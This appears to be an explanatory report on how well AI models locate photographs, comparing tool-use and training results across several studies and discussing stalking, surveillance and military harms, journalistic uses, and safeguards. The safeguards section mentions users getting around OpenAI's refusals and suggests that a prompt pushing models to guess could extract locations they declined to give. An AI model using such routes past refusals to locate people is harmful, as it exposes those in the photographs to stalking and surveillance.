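Anthropic's results show that a model can locate many photographs by viewing each one once and drawing on what it learned in training. Several research groups have measured how much tools add to this ability.

In *Thinking with Map* (2026), researchers gave Qwen3-VL-30B one kind of tool at a time and tested it on 2,500 recent street pictures from China. The map tools let it look up named places and view street and satellite maps. The table shows the share of pictures it placed within each distance:

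| Tool | 500 m | 25 km | 750 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 28.0% | 60.1% |
| Zoom | 1.5% | 26.5% | 53.6% |
| Web search | 1.8% | 29.3% | 49.7% |
| Maps | 16.2% | 28.1% | 44.6% |

Zooming made almost no difference at 500 m, and every tool made the model worse at finding the right part of the country. The researchers suggest that wrong search results from the map tools can lead the model to a distant place. Reinforcement learning with the map tools more than made up for the lost accuracy. The large gain at 500 m may be unusually high because the pictures were taken near places that map services list.

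Zooming helped slightly more in *SpotAgent* (Jia, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to zoom, search the web and convert place names into coordinates. On about 3,000 Flickr photographs, the model placed 38.5% within 25 km of the correct location without the zoom tool and 40.4% with it. The tools together helped most on street pictures with readable writing, such as shop signs, where they raised the share placed within 1 km from 9.2% to 19.7%. A model may be able to read a shop's name without knowing its address, which a search can supply.

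Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *REVERSE*, tested a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-4B, at several stages of training:

| Version | Gave a usable answer | Within 1 km | Within 25 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no tools | 71.3% | 8.5% | 32.3% |
| Original, with zoom and search | 83.0% | 11.2% | 36.0% |
| After training on 4 million located photographs, no tools | 100% | 18.1% | 42.5% |
| After further training with tools | 99.1% | 22.5% | 48.3% |

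Training the original model on photographs with known locations helped more than giving it tools. Both gains come partly from the model answering more often, since a missing answer counts as wrong. But even among usable answers, the share within 1 km rose from 12% to 18% after this training.

The last two versions nearly always answered, so the comparison between them is cleaner. Training with tools added four to six percentage points. Zooming can explain little of this gain, because the model's zoom calls fell from 1.53 per picture before training to 0.07 afterwards. The model still had to choose which part of a picture to search, because its image search takes a cropped region and finds web pages with similar pictures.

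A model can find the right location through search and still give the wrong answer. In one example, the original model's image search identified a sculpture in Zuccotti Park, New York, but the model rejected the result because the buildings looked more like Chicago, and it gave the wrong city. The trained model accepted the same evidence and answered correctly.

Other experiments also found that search can make models worse at locating photographs. In *LocationAgent* (2026), a model with only text search named the right city less often than the same model without the search system. The searching model's prompt forbade it to guess without evidence, and its vague queries returned ambiguous results. Mao and colleagues found that web search improved only 7 of 13 models on the championship rounds and 4 of 13 on their other locations. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored zero in every championship round when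 it could search, largely because it ran out of steps.

Training a model to zoom on general images doesn't seem to make it better at locating photographs. *GeoVista* (2025) compares several 7-billion-parameter models that could all zoom and search the web. Qwen2.5-VL named the right city for 32.6% of pictures. DeepEyes and Mini-o3, both built by training Qwen2.5-VL to crop, scored 30.6% and 11.3%. The GeoVista model, which was trained to zoom and search on geographic questions, scored 72.7%. In *Thinking with Map*, however, it placed only 6.5% of the harder Chinese street pictures within 25 km of the correct location, though that test required coordinates instead of a place name.

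### Harms and legitimate uses

A median error of 37 km leaves an area of about 4,300 square kilometres to search, far too large to find a person in. The danger comes from photographs that a model places much more precisely, and from combining a rough location with other information. If a stalker already knows which city someone lives in, a picture that narrows this down to a neighbourhood can put the person at risk.

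Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* (2026) lists further harms, including covert surveillance, doxxing, discriminatory policing and threats against women. Companies could also earn money from locations that users never chose to share. People may be less willing to attend a protest or speak freely if they expect others to trace their pictures.

Anthropic argues that much of the information that could identify or locate people is already online or for sale, and that the cost of hiring a trained analyst to search through it has often protected them. Cheap automated analysis could allow individuals and small groups to do this work, and governments to do far more of it. Anthropic reports that its threat intelligence team has already found people misusing its models for surveillance.

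Wrong answers can also be harmful. A mistaken location could send a harasser to a stranger's home. Postma and Ramalho warn that an error in military targeting can kill people. Haas and colleagues note that the US Department of Defense and the US Army had funded recent research on locating photographs, and argue that such military work needs particular scrutiny.

The same ability has legitimate uses, such as helping journalists check whether an event happened where someone claims it did. Eliot Higgins of Bellingcat, in a comment Willison quoted in April 2025, compared the new models to an electric whisk. The models do the same job faster, but someone still has to check the result. A journalist can compare a suggested street with satellite pictures and discard it if the buildings don't match.

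Rescuers might also use a model to narrow the search for a lost hiker, based on the hiker's photograph. But the model's error would need to be much smaller than is typical, and forests were among the hardest scenes for PIGEON.

### Rules, refusals and defences

Privacy International calls for common approaches to assessing and reducing the risks, and warns of gaps in legal accountability. It also points out that most people don't know that widely available AI tools can locate their photographs even with the GPS data removed.

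Developers have mostly relied on refusals and monitoring. Tom's Hardware noted in 2025 that inventive users may be able to get around OpenAI's safeguards for a while. Anthropic has added classifiers, separate programs that detect and block misuse. Those in its September post target requests about weapons development, and Anthropic expects them to be imperfect. Requests to locate a photograph are especially hard to judge, because a journalist and a stalker can upload the same picture and ask the same question.

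Bellingcat's test provides little evidence that refusals stop ordinary requests to locate photographs. GeoSeer, a commercial location service, declined four of the 52 photographs as unsuitable, and one Mistral model declined one because it contained too little information, but privacy was not the stated reason in either case.

A model may also be able to locate a photograph even when it declines to answer. On one set of locations that Mao and colleagues chose, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3 often responded with "don't know", but when they did give a location they averaged more than 4,300 points, equivalent to an error of roughly 200 km. They may have answered mainly the easier questions, but a prompt that got them to guess more often could still reveal where more of the photographs were taken.

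Haas and colleagues took a stricter approach and kept PIGEON's trained parameters private. This secrecy prevents others from running the model, but it is less useful as a general safeguard now that downloadable models such as Kimi K3 can locate photographs without special training. Once someone has downloaded such a model, its developer can't monitor how they use it or withdraw it.

People who share photographs can remove the metadata, which hides the exact coordinates but leaves the visual clues. Willison's screenshots had no metadata, and o3 could still make good guesses.

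Cropping a photograph removes some clues to where it was taken, but a strong model may still be able to locate it. When Mao and colleagues cut away the top or bottom half of every view, Claude Opus 4.8 kept 98% of its score and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept only 33%. The models in this test could turn the camera to recover some of what was missing, so cropping a single photograph may offer more protection than these figures suggest.

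The text around a picture can also reveal its location. In another of Anthropic's tests, models received a week of posts by each of 1,697 Twitter users and could search the web. At least one model reliably placed 135 of these users (8%) within 1 km of their likely home. Most of the 135 had named a street, a student hall or a local venue, so removing every photograph would not have been enough to hide where they lived.
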